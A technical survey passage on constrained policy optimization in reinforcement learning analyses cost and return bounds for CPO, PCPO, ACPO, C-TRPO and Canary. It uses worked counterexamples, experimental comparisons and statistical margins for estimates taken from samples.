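The bound on return has a more serious gap. Yang and colleagues prove it by dropping the reward surrogate, which is valid only if that surrogate is at least zero. In the quadratic approximation, this holds for a feasible start. For an infeasible start, the projection may have to give up reward, and their proof for that case only refers back to the feasible one. Suppose the same robot also earns 1 for each step in the zone, the limit is 4.41, and δ = 0.0001. PCPO moves p from 0.5 to 0.49, so the return falls by 0.09, but Theorem 3.2 allows a loss of only 0.020. At γ = 0.995 the bound still holds, because the loss it allows is larger than ε/(1−γ), which no loss can exceed.

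### What the experiments compared

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on two kinds of robot task and two traffic tasks, with five runs each. They report that, on average, PCPO earned about 15 per cent more reward and had 3.5 times fewer constraint violations. For the simplest robot, PCPO had 66 times less cumulative violation than CPO at the same reward in one task and 15 times less in another.

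These results support using the projection to get back under the cost limit, but the experimental settings put CPO at a disadvantage. All the algorithms used δ = 0.0001, one hundredth of the value in the 2017 experiments. The length of a CPO recovery step is proportional to √δ, so each step was about a tenth as long. The length of PCPO's projection is not limited by δ. The cost limit in the traffic tasks was zero, so if costs are never negative, any policy that incurred a cost was over the limit.

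PCPO also has a version that measures closeness by the Euclidean distance between parameters. The theorems don't cover this version. In the experiments, it kept to the constraints better than the KL version, but its rewards were less steady. Yang and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of H can send the KL projection in a bad direction.

### Cost per step as γ approaches 1

For a robot that works without a natural end, the cost per step is often a better measure than a discounted total. Multiplying J_C by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average cost per step. Doing the same to the 2017 bound gives

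(1−γ)·(J_C(π') − J_C(π)) ≤ E[A_C^π(s,a)] + 2γε_C/(1−γ) · E[TV(s)],

with s from d^π and a from π' in the first expectation.

Multiplying by 1−γ removes only one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) in the penalty, and ε_C doesn't shrink to offset the other as γ approaches 1. Advantages are differences between values, and the part of the value that grows like 1/(1−γ) is the same in every state, so it cancels. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) proves that the advantages approach finite limits and that the lower bounds on return from 2015 and 2017 go to minus infinity. The upper bound on cost goes to plus infinity in the same way.

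The original lingering robot, with Δ = 0.5, shows the divergence. Both columns are costs per step, which can't exceed 1.

| γ | True policy-shift error | 2017 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 4.85 |
| 0.999 | 0.050 | 49.9 |

The true error settles at 0.05 because differences between the two policies' state visits soon fade in this task. The 2017 proof does not account for this fading.

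### Replacing the discount factor with a mixing quantity

Zhang and Ross work directly with the long-run average. Let ρ_C(π) be the average cost per step when the robot follows π forever, and let d^π now be the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time in each state. Advantages become undiscounted sums of how far each step's cost lies above or below the average. The performance difference lemma still holds, without the factor 1/(1−γ):

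ρ_C(π') − ρ_C(π) = E[A_C^π(s,a)], with s from d^π' and a from π'.

What changes is the bound on the distance between d^π' and d^π. As in Lemma 3, the one-step difference between the two policies is at most 2E[TV(s)] on average, and the robot carries it into later steps. Zhang and Ross add up what remains of it with the matrix

Z' = (I − P' + P'_∞)⁻¹,

where every row of P'_∞ is the new policy's stationary distribution. In the discounted proof, (I − γP')⁻¹ plays this role. Here the sum stays finite without discounting because the chain of states gradually forgets its past.

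To measure the size of this effect, they use Kemeny's constant κ. Pick a target state at random from the stationary distribution and count the expected number of steps until the robot arrives there, or returns if it is there already. The answer, κ, is the same from every starting state. With κ' for the new policy's constant, their lemmas give

|ρ_C(π') − ρ_C(π) − E[A_C^π(s,a)]| ≤ 2(κ'−1)·ε_C·E[TV(s)], with s from d^π and a from π'.

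Here κ'−1 replaces the factor γ/(1−γ) from the discounted bound. For a two-state chain, κ−1 is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities of leaving each state. The lingering robot enters the zone with probability 0.1 and leaves it with probability 0.4, so κ'−1 = 2. The penalty is 0.1, which is twice the true error. Replacing ε_C with the half-spread makes the bound exact.

The published theorem is looser because it uses the largest κ of any policy instead of κ', and because it averages absolute advantages instead of taking the absolute value of the average advantage. The average of absolute advantages is not zero when the two policies are the same, so the published penalty shrinks in proportion to the policy change, while the penalty from the lemmas shrinks with the square of that change.

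### What the chain must satisfy

The bound with κ requires every stationary policy to produce an ergodic chain, which means the robot must be able to get from any state to any other and its visits must not follow a fixed cycle. A pit that the robot can't leave violates this assumption. In an appendix, Zhang and Ross allow states that the robot eventually leaves for good, as long as it always ends up in the same group of recurring states. This allows one pit but not two separate ones, because the long-run cost would then depend on which pit the robot fell into.

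Even the two-state robot violates both assumptions if it can adopt a policy that never moves. Both hold if every policy must give each action a probability of at least 0.01, but the largest κ−1 over all such policies is then 50, compared with 2 for the lingering policy.

Slow mixing brings back much of the problem that a discount factor near 1 caused, because κ and the penalty grow as the chain mixes more slowly. In a two-state chain, halving both probabilities of leaving doubles κ−1. It also doubles the difference in long-run cost between starting in one state and the other, and advantages and ε_C can grow with that difference. Keeping the same allowance may then require a δ one-sixteenth as large.

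Kemeny's constant can also be large when the chain mixes quickly. Suppose a robot chooses its next location uniformly at random from N locations at every step. No chain mixes faster, but the robot takes N steps on average to reach a particular location, so κ−1 = N−1. With 1,000 locations, the penalty is larger than with a discount factor of 0.995. The appendix bound replaces κ'−1 with the largest sum of absolute values in any row of Z', which is only 1 here. For the lingering robot, this sum is 2.6, slightly worse than κ'−1. Half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows of Z' is never worse than either, because the one-step differences sum to zero. It is 1 for the random robot and 2 for the lingering one.

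For a trust-region update with a limit b̄ on the average cost, the same steps that led to Proposition 2 give

ρ_C(π') ≤ b̄ + √(2δ)·(κ'−1)·ε_C.

Zhang and Ross say that their theorem yields a worst-case guarantee of this kind, which contradicts an earlier claim that methods such as CPO can't handle average costs. Their experiments concern only reward. On a simulated humanoid, their average-reward version of TRPO scored 50 per cent higher than TRPO with its best discount factor over runs of up to 1,000 steps, and 913 per cent higher over runs of up to 10,000. The practical algorithm doesn't calculate κ, so these results support the average criterion but don't test the bound.

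### ACPO and its eigenvalue bound

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, built a complete constrained algorithm on this approach, which they first posted in 2023. ACPO is CPO's trust-region update with long-run averages in place of discounted sums. They also assume an ergodic chain, but replace κ−1 with a quantity that depends on the eigenvalues λ_i of its transition matrix:

σ = max 1/√(1−λ_i), over all eigenvalues except the one equal to 1.

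With σ* for the largest σ of any policy, their bound on cost is

ρ_C(π') ≤ ρ_C(π) + E[A_C^π(s,a)] + 2σ*·ε_C·E[TV(s)].

They describe the result as tighter and easier to compute than Zhang and Ross's. The bound is smaller but false in general. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, leaving each with probability 0.01 per step, and that the first room costs 1 per step and the second costs 0. Its average cost is 0.5. In the first room, the new policy takes another action with probability 0.01, and under that action the robot leaves with probability 0.99. Every available policy produces an ergodic chain.

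Under the surrogate, the average cost falls to 0.255. The average TV distance is 0.005, ε_C is 0.49 and σ* is 7.07, so the penalty is 0.035 and ACPO's bound is 0.290. The true average cost is 0.336, which exceeds this bound. The bound from Zhang and Ross's lemmas, with κ' − 1 = 33.6, is 0.419 and holds.

The error is in the bound on the stationary distributions. The proof in *ACPO* needs an upper limit on κ'−1, which Zhang and Ross show equals the sum of 1/(1−λ_i) over the same eigenvalues. Agnihotri and colleagues instead use an average of 1/√(1−λ_i), which is far too small when an eigenvalue is close to 1. The bound therefore fails most easily for slowly mixing chains, where the agent most needs it. Replacing σ* with κ'−1 corrects the bound.

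Their worst-case theorem for each update has a further problem. It allows an excess cost of

√(2(δ + V_max))·σ·ε_C,

where σ belongs to the new policy and V_max is the largest squared excess of any constraint. This imitates PCPO's δ + R, but the theorem omits the coefficient that turns a squared cost into a divergence, although the lemma behind it includes one. Measuring costs in cents instead of dollars would multiply V_max by 10,000 without changing the task.

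The theorem also doesn't need V_max, because it concerns the exact solution of the trust-region update, whose divergence is at most δ by definition. It does not apply if the update has no solution. The lemma covers a reward step followed by a projection, which ACPO does not use.

ACPO's recovery step combines CPO's cost-reducing direction, with weight t, and the direction that lowers the reward, with weight 1−t. Agnihotri and colleagues reason that lowering the reward will also lower the cost, which is true only in tasks where reward and cost conflict. In their experiments, t = 0.75 and t = 1 (CPO's original step) worked best.

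Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), again includes the eigenvalue lemma among ACPO's new elements. Its introduction also states informally that the change in return is at most a mixing factor times the surrogate. This can't hold in general either, since the return can rise when the surrogate is zero. The thesis extends the approach to tasks with a fixed number of steps, using a separate advantage function for each step.

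In experiments where a simple robot gathers objects, ACPO's average reward was 52.5 per cent higher than CPO's and 36.1 per cent higher than PCPO's, without more constraint violation. It violated the constraints more in the traffic tasks, but still did better than the other algorithms. The false bound doesn't undermine these results, because the practical algorithm never uses σ*. The size of ACPO's advantage is less certain, because Agnihotri and colleagues ran CPO and PCPO only with γ = 0.999. Zhang and Ross had found that TRPO worked best at 0.99 or 0.95, depending on the task, so part of the advantage may come from a poor choice of discount factor for CPO and PCPO.

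## Updates designed to shrink the allowed violation, 2017 to 2026

Even with exact quantities, Proposition 2 allows a CPO update to exceed the cost limit by Γε_C, where

Γ = √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)²

is about 5,629 at CPO's settings. Achiam and colleagues did not count on the actual excess being small. In four of their five tasks, the agent had to meet a stricter limit than the one on its true cost.

### Charging for danger in advance

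In those tasks, CPO constrains a shaped cost instead of the true one:

C⁺ = C + w·F(s).

F(s) is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps, and w is a weight. A robot heading for the forbidden zone therefore incurs cost before it arrives. The network has one hidden layer of 32 units, and the agent trains it further after each batch of data.

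F is never negative, so J_C⁺ is at least J_C, however poor the predictions are. Applying Proposition 2 to the shaped cost gives

J_C(π') ≤ b − w·J_F(π') + Γ·ε_C⁺,

where J_F is the expected discounted sum of F, and ε_C⁺ is the counterpart of ε_C for the shaped cost. The penalty term does not shrink, and it can grow, because ε_C⁺ may be larger than ε_C. The protection comes from the surcharge w·J_F. When the shaped cost return is 10, the surcharge can't exceed 10, whereas Proposition 2 already allows an excess of 56 when ε_C is only 0.01. The surcharge can therefore absorb errors of ordinary size but not the worst case.

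Shaping can still make the limit much stricter. Suppose T = 20, w = 1, the predictor is accurate, and a robot enters the zone once, for a single step. Shaping adds 1 to the cost of each of the 20 steps before the visit, so before discounting, the visit adds 21 to the total shaped cost instead of 1.

The shaped limit also changes during training because the agent updates the predictor at each iteration. A policy that met the limit under one predictor may violate it under the next.

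### What CPO's experiments measured

In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow band. For the simplest robot, the circle has a radius of 15 and the band extends 2.5 to either side of the centre. The best safe path follows the edges of the band and crosses from one to the other. In the Gather task, a robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

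Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both Circle and Gather, and a simple humanoid on Circle only. They ran each point-mass task with 5 random seeds and the other tasks with 10. The horizon T was 5 steps for the point mass on Circle and 20 for the ant and humanoid. The weight w was 1 except for the ant on Gather, where it was 0.01. They did not use shaping for the point mass on Gather because its episodes last only 15 steps.

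In every task that used shaping, the main learning curves plot the shaped cost rather than the true cost. They show that CPO kept the shaped cost, which it was constraining, close to the limit. The plotted cost followed the limit almost exactly in two tasks, the point mass on Circle and on Gather. Circle used shaping, so only Gather shows such close tracking of the true cost.

A separate comparison of CPO with and without shaping does use the true cost. Achiam and colleagues report that shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and that CPO nearly met the constraint even without it. They plot the results but give no figures for the remaining violation or for any return lost to the stricter limit.

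"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compares CPO with a primal-dual method, which penalizes cost using a coefficient that it adjusts gradually. On Circle, the ant trained with the primal-dual method roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the coefficient. CPO avoids this lag by computing a new coefficient at every update. Fixed coefficients also worked badly on this task. With a coefficient of 1, the ant did not keep to the limit, and with 5 it never learned to earn reward.

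### A trust region that narrows near the limit

Cost shaping leaves the trust region unchanged. Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, introduced, changes the region itself. Let m = b − J_C(π) be the old policy's margin below the limit, and m' = m − L_C(π') the predicted margin of the new policy. C-TRPO maximises the usual surrogate for return subject to

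K + β·D(m', m) ≤ δ,

where K is the average KL divergence, β is a weight, and D grows as the two margins move apart. To construct D, the designer chooses a convex function φ of the margin and measures how far φ(m') lies above the tangent to φ at m. Two choices are

- φ(x) = −ln x, which gives D = m'/m − 1 − ln(m'/m),
- φ(x) = x ln x, which gives D = m' ln(m'/m) − m' + m.

With the first choice, D grows without limit as the predicted cost approaches b. With the second, which Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, D approaches the finite value m, although its slope becomes infinite at b. The trust region can then extend to b if βm is less than δ. With either choice, the algorithm excludes every policy whose predicted cost is above b.

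The ideal version of the method uses the new policy's true margin and puts the old policy first in both divergences, which makes D infinite at the limit for both choices of φ. With exact solutions and a safe starting policy, it would never violate the constraint. But the agent can't compute the new policy's true margin. The practical version substitutes the surrogate and reverses the order of the policies, so it is subject to the policy-shift error again.

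The example of the lingering robot shows how much the extra term shortens a step. The robot's cost return is 0.9 and its limit is 1.03. Suppose it earns reward in the zone, so it raises its probability of staying there as far as each rule allows. The table uses δ = 0.01 and β = 1.

| Rule | Probability of staying | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.26 | 1.030 | 1.051 |
| C-TRPO, −ln x | 0.12 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
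| C-TRPO, x ln x | 0.15 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| C-TRPO, x ln x, costs scaled by 1−γ | 0.22 | 0.994 | 1.005 |

All three C-TRPO updates keep the true cost below the limit. The last two rows describe the same task in different units. The x ln x term is proportional to the unit of cost, while the −ln x term depends only on the ratio of the margins. So with x ln x, β = 1 may restrict the update strongly in one task and weakly in another.

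### Where the 2017 bound enters C-TRPO's guarantees

Proposition 4.1 of Milosevic and colleagues concerns the return. In unscaled returns, it is

J(π') − J(π) ≥ −Γε,

the same guarantee as Proposition 1 of 2017. The 2017 proof, which rests on Corollary 3, carries over because the new trust region still contains the old policy and D is never negative, so K is still at most δ.

Proposition 4.3 covers the cost:

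J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π') + √(2δ(β))·γε_C/(1−γ)², with δ(β) = δ − βD.

Its proof also starts from Corollary 3, then applies the trust region's limit, K ≤ δ − βD. The predicted cost is at most b, so the true cost exceeds b by at most the last term. In the −ln x row of the table, nearly all of δ goes to D, and δ(β) is only about 0.0002. The allowed violation is therefore about a seventh of CPO's for the same ε_C.

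Milosevic and colleagues state both propositions with 1−γ in place of (1−γ)² because they scale returns by 1−γ. This would be correct if the advantages were unscaled, but the paper's definitions scale them too, so the formulas lack a factor of 1/(1−γ).

The saving from β depends on how much the predicted cost changes. If the update leaves it unchanged, D is zero and C-TRPO has the same allowance as CPO. In the two-token response from earlier, which costs 1 if the tokens match, raising the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.57 leaves the predicted cost at 0.5. The KL divergence per token is 0.0098, so the new policy is in the trust region for δ = 0.01 at every β. Its true expected cost is 0.51, which would break a limit of 0.505. This contradicts the claim by Milosevic and colleagues that the bound becomes J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) for very large β.

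They also prove that with infinitely small steps, exact gradients and a sufficiently flexible policy class, the policy never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe policy. The extra term therefore changes the intermediate policies without changing the optimum.

### C-TRPO's measured violations

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, using five runs of 10 million steps for each. A robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit in four of the tasks and navigate around hazards in the other four. They measured cost regret, the total amount by which the cost exceeded its limit over all updates.

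| Task | Regret, CPO | Regret, C-TRPO | Return, CPO | Return, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 1,324 | 244 | 3,107 | 3,099 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 1,142 | 105 | 2,824 | 2,834 |
| Hopper, speed | 3,568 | 1,056 | 1,696 | 1,669 |
| Humanoid, speed | 117 | 186 | 5,570 | 5,513 |
| Racecar-Circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Point-Goal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| Point-Push | 2,701 | 2,626 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
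| Car-Button | 6,067 | 6,300 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

C-TRPO had less regret in six of the eight tasks, though by under 3 per cent in two of them. The large reductions were in three of the speed tasks and Racecar-Circle, with almost no loss of return. C-TRPO still had some regret in every task, whereas the ideal version would have none.

Part of the improvement could come from C-TRPO's recovery rule. Once a policy exceeds the limit b, C-TRPO makes updates that only reduce cost until the cost falls below 0.8b, whereas CPO returns to normal updates as soon as the policy is feasible. Milosevic and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without the stricter rule. The rule reduced violations for both, but C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it, which is good evidence that the modified trust region helps by itself.

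Increasing β further does not necessarily help. In the ant's speed task, return began to fall when β was above 1, which Milosevic and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the estimate of D. They also found that P3O, which adds a penalty for violations to its objective, had less regret than C-TRPO in six of the eight tasks, but its return in Racecar-Circle was 0.9, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO.

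### Limiting the chance of an expensive run

Shaped costs and modified trust regions control only the average cost. Let C now be the discounted cost of a single run, with mean J_C and variance σ². Canary, the algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, is designed to keep P(C > b), the probability that a run's cost exceeds b, at or below a chosen level p.

Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability for any distribution with a given mean and variance. If J_C < b, then

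P(C ≥ b) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (b − J_C)²).

The right-hand side is at most p exactly when

B(π) = (1/p − 1)σ² − (b − J_C)² ≤ 0.

At p = 0.02, this requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

The agent also has to predict the variance of a policy it hasn't run. If c_t is the cost at step t and y_t the discounted cost accumulated before it, then

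C² = Σ_t γ^t·(γ^t c_t² + 2y_t c_t).

The expectation of C² is an ordinary cost return if the state also records y_t and γ^t, so the 2017 bound applies to it directly. The square of the mean, J_C², is not the return of any per-step cost, so Canary predicts J_C and squares the prediction.

Theorem 4.1 bounds the violation after an update whose predicted values satisfy B ≤ 0 and J_C ≤ b. Let ε₂ be the counterpart of ε_C for the cost that adds up to C². Then

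B(π') ≤ Γ·[(1/p − 1)·ε₂ + 2|b|·ε_C + (2ε_C/p)·(|J_C(π)| + ε_C/(1−γ))],

J_C(π') ≤ b + Γε_C.

The three terms in the square brackets account for the errors in predicting the second moment, the mean and the squared mean. The last term comes from factoring a difference of two squares into the error in predicting J_C and the sum of its true and predicted values. The second inequality again follows from Proposition 2.

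A small p makes the first bound very loose. If we use CPO's γ and δ with b = 10, p = 0.02, J_C(π) = 5 and ε_C = 0.01, and ignore ε₂, the theorem allows B to reach about 40,500. For a new policy whose mean cost is also 5, this permits a standard deviation of 29, while the constraint allows at most 0.71.

The paper attributes the bound's looseness near γ = 1 to the factor of 1/(1−γ)² in Γ, but the term containing ε_C/(1−γ) grows as 1/(1−γ)³. If ε_C stays the same, keeping that term constant when 1−γ is halved requires dividing δ by 64, rather than the 16 implied by the squared factor alone. The paper also states that the theorem does not account for errors in the estimated advantages and moments.

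The paper's experiments used undiscounted costs over finite episodes. Γ is infinite when γ = 1, so the theorem gives no bound for these runs. The table shows the average probability of exceeding the limit in the second half of training, followed by the return, for p = 0.02 and 30 runs per task. For this comparison, CPO's cost was 1 for any run that exceeded b. CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst 2 per cent of runs.

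| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a battery budget | 0.030; 203 | 0.038; 123 | 0.002; 81 |
| Point robot among hazards | 0.060; 12.1 | 0.015; 6.4 | 0.011; 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | 0.041; 0.96 | 0.020; 0.93 | 0.016; 0.67 |

Canary was the only algorithm to average below 0.02 in all three tasks, and it had a lower return than CPO and CVaR-CPO in each. The comparison with CPO overstates how much return is lost to safety, because CPO broke the limit. The comparison with CVaR-CPO on the point robot is fairer, because both algorithms kept 87 per cent of runs below 0.02. Canary's return there was lower by 2.4, but the standard errors are 0.6 and 2.0, so the difference could be chance.

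In the first two tasks, Canary did not meet its own constraint, which required the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. In the median run, the mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit for the ant and 5.0 for the point robot. The violation probability stayed low because Cantelli's inequality is conservative for these cost distributions. The distributions are still far from normal, since a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give the ant a violation probability about two million times lower than the actual one.

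### What each margin costs

The methods are easier to compare on a task where the best policy under each constraint is known, such as the PCPO example. In that example, the robot chooses "in" with the same probability q in both states, and its return and cost return are both 9q. The table gives the highest q that each constraint permits when b = 4.5, assuming exact values and an accurate failure predictor.

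| Method | Penalty term | Highest q | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Γε_C | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| CPO with shaping, T = 5, w = 1 | Γε_C⁺, less the surcharge | 0.088 | 0.80 |
| C-TRPO | Γε_C·√(δ(β)/δ) | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| Canary, p = 0.02 | Γε_C for the mean, Theorem 4.1 for B | 0.076 | 0.68 |

C-TRPO is the only one of the three modifications that reduces the penalty term, and it can still approach the best return that the original limit allows. It does so more slowly because its steps shorten as the margin shrinks. Cost shaping and Canary leave the 2017 penalty in place and keep the policy further from the limit, so they lose return permanently. With shaping, the loss depends heavily on the horizon T, and a horizon of 20 steps would reduce the highest q to 0.027.

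Canary's loss has two causes. Canary limits the chance of a high-cost run to 2 per cent, which is stricter than limiting the average cost and would by itself reduce q to about 0.28. It also uses Cantelli's inequality instead of the actual distribution, which reduces q further, to 0.076.

The surrogate is exact in this task, so CPO has no policy-shift error. Shaping therefore reduces return here to protect only against errors in the estimates.

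## What is guaranteed when everything is estimated from samples

Proposition 2 of "Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) treats the old policy's cost return, the surrogate and the average KL divergence as known. In practice, CPO estimates all three from one batch of recorded runs of the old policy (rollouts). For the ant on the Circle task, Achiam and colleagues collected 100,000 steps per update, or 200 rollouts of 500 steps, with γ = 0.995 and a cost limit of b = 10. These settings let us calculate how far some of the estimates can be from the true values.

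### What one batch can reveal

J_C(π) is the easiest quantity to estimate. Each rollout gives one discounted total cost, and the agent averages the 200 totals. The old policy was fixed before the agent gathered the batch, so ordinary confidence bounds apply. If the task continues after step 500, the average leaves out later costs of up to γ^500/(1−γ) = 16.3, and more rollouts don't reduce that error.

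The surrogate is harder to estimate because, although the action ratios are exact, the agent has to estimate the cost advantage of each recorded action. It can do this from the costs that followed, which are noisy, or from a critic, which may be wrong.

The agent can compute the KL divergence exactly in any given state, so only the average over states is uncertain. But a state too rare to appear in the batch could have a very large divergence. The TV distance is bounded, so we can put a confidence bound on its average. With 200 rollouts, however, a standard 95 per cent margin is about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.071 limit that the trust region is supposed to enforce.

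No batch can certify ε_C without further assumptions, because a state missing from the batch may determine it. Two buildings could be identical except that one has a pit behind a certain door. The old policy opens that door in one rollout out of a million and never steps into the pit, but the new policy would step into it half the time. In a batch of 200 rollouts, there is a 99.98 per cent chance that the old policy never opens the door, in which case the data would look the same in both buildings. But ε_C is about 100 in the building with the pit and may be close to zero in the other.

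The agent can compute the action probabilities of its old and new policies even in states it hasn't visited. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the new policy's expected cost advantage in a state is at most the TV distance between the two policies there, divided by 1−γ. If the KL divergence were at most 0.01 in every state, ε_C would be at most 14. Proposition 2 would then allow an excess cost of about 80,000, far above the maximum cost return of 200. A useful limit on ε_C has to come from outside the batch, for example from a simulator that can start in any state or from knowing how much harm a single action can do.

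### The bound that remains

Write Ĵ_C(π), L̂_C(π') and K̂ for the batch estimates. CPO chooses a policy with Ĵ_C(π) + L̂_C(π') ≤ b and K̂ ≤ δ. Suppose that, except with a total probability of η, these estimates fall short of their long-run averages by at most e_J, e_L and e_K. Then with probability at least 1−η,

J_C(π') ≤ b + √(2(δ + e_K))·γε_C/(1−γ)² + e_J + e_L + B.

The second term is the policy-shift penalty, with the trust region widened to allow for the error in K̂. B is the critic bias, the amount by which the surrogate would still be too low after averaging over infinitely many batches. The proof adds the errors to the two constraints that CPO checks, then applies Corollaries 2 and 3.

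More data shrinks e_J, e_L and e_K but doesn't change the other two terms. The probability statement doesn't cover ε_C, which has to be known or assumed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* omits estimation errors from its bounds, as CPO does.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) includes one additive error of this kind. Its algorithm must keep a benefit above a limit under the worst case in a set of possible transition probabilities. If the agent misjudges the current policy's worst-case benefit by up to some amount, the theorem allows the benefit to fall short of the limit by up to that much more. The theorem has no term for sampling error.

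The theorem covers unvisited states by assuming that every state has a positive chance of being a starting state. Covering them this way makes the bound very loose. With two actions, γ = 0.995 and a step size of 0.001, the bound allows a shortfall of at least 760,000, even though the total benefit can't exceed 200.

### The margin on the current cost

How large is e_J for the ant? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that assumes nothing about the costs except their range. For n independent values in a range of width W, the true mean exceeds the sample average by more than

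W·√(ln(1/η)/(2n))

with probability at most η. If each step costs 0 or 1, a rollout's discounted cost lies between 0 and 183.7. With 200 rollouts and η = 0.05, the margin is 15.9.

That margin is larger than the limit. Even if the ant never left the safe band in any of the 200 rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality would only show that its expected cost is below 15.9. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 50,000 rollouts, or 25 million steps for a single update. Achiam and colleagues constrained the shaped cost, which can reach 2 per step, so the margin doubles to 32 and the number of rollouts needed to reduce it to 1 quadruples.

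Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for rollouts that cost either nothing or the maximum. A variance-based bound also uses the sample standard deviation s, and its margin is

s·√(2 ln(2/η)/n) + 7W·ln(2/η)/(3(n−1)).

The first part depends on how much the costs actually vary. The second still depends on the full range, but shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. Student's t-test drops the second part and assumes the sample average is normally distributed. The table compares the three for the unshaped cost, assuming a standard deviation of 10.

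| Bound | Margin with 200 rollouts | Rollouts for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 15.9 | 50,500 |
| Variance-based | 9.9 | 3,100 |
| Student's t | 1.2 | 270 |

The variance-based bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's when costs vary little. If the mean cost is 10, the standard deviation can be at most 41.7, and at that maximum the two bounds give about the same margin.

The small margin from the t-test is a reasonable guide to the ordinary error and helps explain how CPO can stay near its limit with 200 rollouts, but it is not a guarantee. Suppose one rollout in 100 has the maximum cost and the rest have zero cost, so the true mean is 1.84. There is a 13 per cent chance that all 200 sampled rollouts have zero cost. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and the t-test puts the upper bound at zero. This 13 per cent error rate is well above the test's nominal 5 per cent. The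 variance-based margin would still be 7.9, which covers the true mean.

### When the critic is wrong

Using the critic as f in the 2017 theorem avoids the bias term B. The theorem still holds, but with a larger penalty, in which ε_f replaces ε_C. If the critic is wrong by at most h in every state, ε_f can exceed ε_C by up to (1+γ)h. With h = 1 and CPO's settings, this can raise the allowed excess by as much as 11,230.

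It is much cheaper to keep the true ε_C and account for the bias separately. Replacing exact values with the critic's changes each one-step error by γ times the critic's error in the next state, minus its error in the current state. The part for the current state has no effect on the surrogate, because the ratios minus one average to zero. This gives

B ≤ 2γh·E[TV(s)]/(1−γ),

which is about 28 for the same critic and an average TV distance of 0.071. That is still nearly three times the ant's limit, and it requires knowing h. The version with ε_f doesn't, although ε_f is itself a maximum over all states.

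A larger batch won't necessarily make the critic accurate. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* points out that with function approximation, errors in the value estimates can corrupt policy updates even with infinite data.

CPO's surrogate uses the generalized advantage estimate (GAE), which sums the critic's one-step errors from the current step of the rollout onward, weighting the error l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. Only the first error remains at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the sum equals the observed future cost minus the critic's prediction for the current state, which removes the critic bias but keeps all the noise of the rollout.

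For λ above 0, the surrogate no longer matches the theorem with f as the critic. A short calculation shows that it matches the theorem for a different function,

F(s) = f(s) + λG(s),

where G(s) is the expected sum of the critic's one-step errors from state s onwards under the old policy, with the same weights (γλ)^l. The reason is that the later errors add γλG(s') to the one-step error, on average, which has the same effect as replacing f(s') with F(s'). This assumes that the surrogate weights each estimate by the ratio minus one, as in the 2017 theorem.

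The bound therefore still holds with GAE, but its penalty must use ε_F. Measuring the penalty from the critic's one-step errors can make it far too small. For example, if a critic predicts zero everywhere in a task where each step costs 0 or 1, its one-step errors are just the costs, so ε_f is at most 1. But with λ = 1, F is the true value function and ε_F is the true ε_C, which was about 100 in the building with the pit.

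The error in F is a weighted average of the critic's errors over the coming steps, multiplied by (1−λ)/(1−γλ). Achiam and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for the ant's cost advantages, which makes this factor 0.995 and limits the average to about two steps. Errors that change sign from one step to the next partly cancel, but an error that persists across a large region hardly shrinks.

### Choosing and checking a policy on the same data

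An ordinary confidence bound applies to a policy that was fixed before anyone saw the data. CPO uses the data to choose the new policy, which favours policies whose estimated costs happen to be too low. Suppose the true value of the predicted cost is 1 above the limit for each of 100 candidates, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each candidate then has a 2.3 per cent chance of appearing to meet the limit, and the chance that at least one does is 90 per cent.

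The margin e_L therefore has to hold simultaneously for every policy that the agent could have chosen. For a finite list of candidates, Hoeffding's margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so a million candidates need a margin only 2.4 times as large as a single candidate does. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, and the margin then depends on how many parameters the network has.

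A rough calculation with the usual linear and quadratic approximations gives the size of the effect for the ant. Suppose that each advantage estimate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and treat the N steps in the batch as independent. For a direction fixed in advance, the error in the predicted cost at the edge of the trust region has a standard deviation of

σ·√(2δ/N)/(1−γ).

For σ = 1, this is 0.09. The largest error over all directions is about √p times as large, where p is the number of parameters. The ant's policy network has 32 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 8 outputs. Including the variances, it has about 4,460 parameters, so the largest error is about 6.0.

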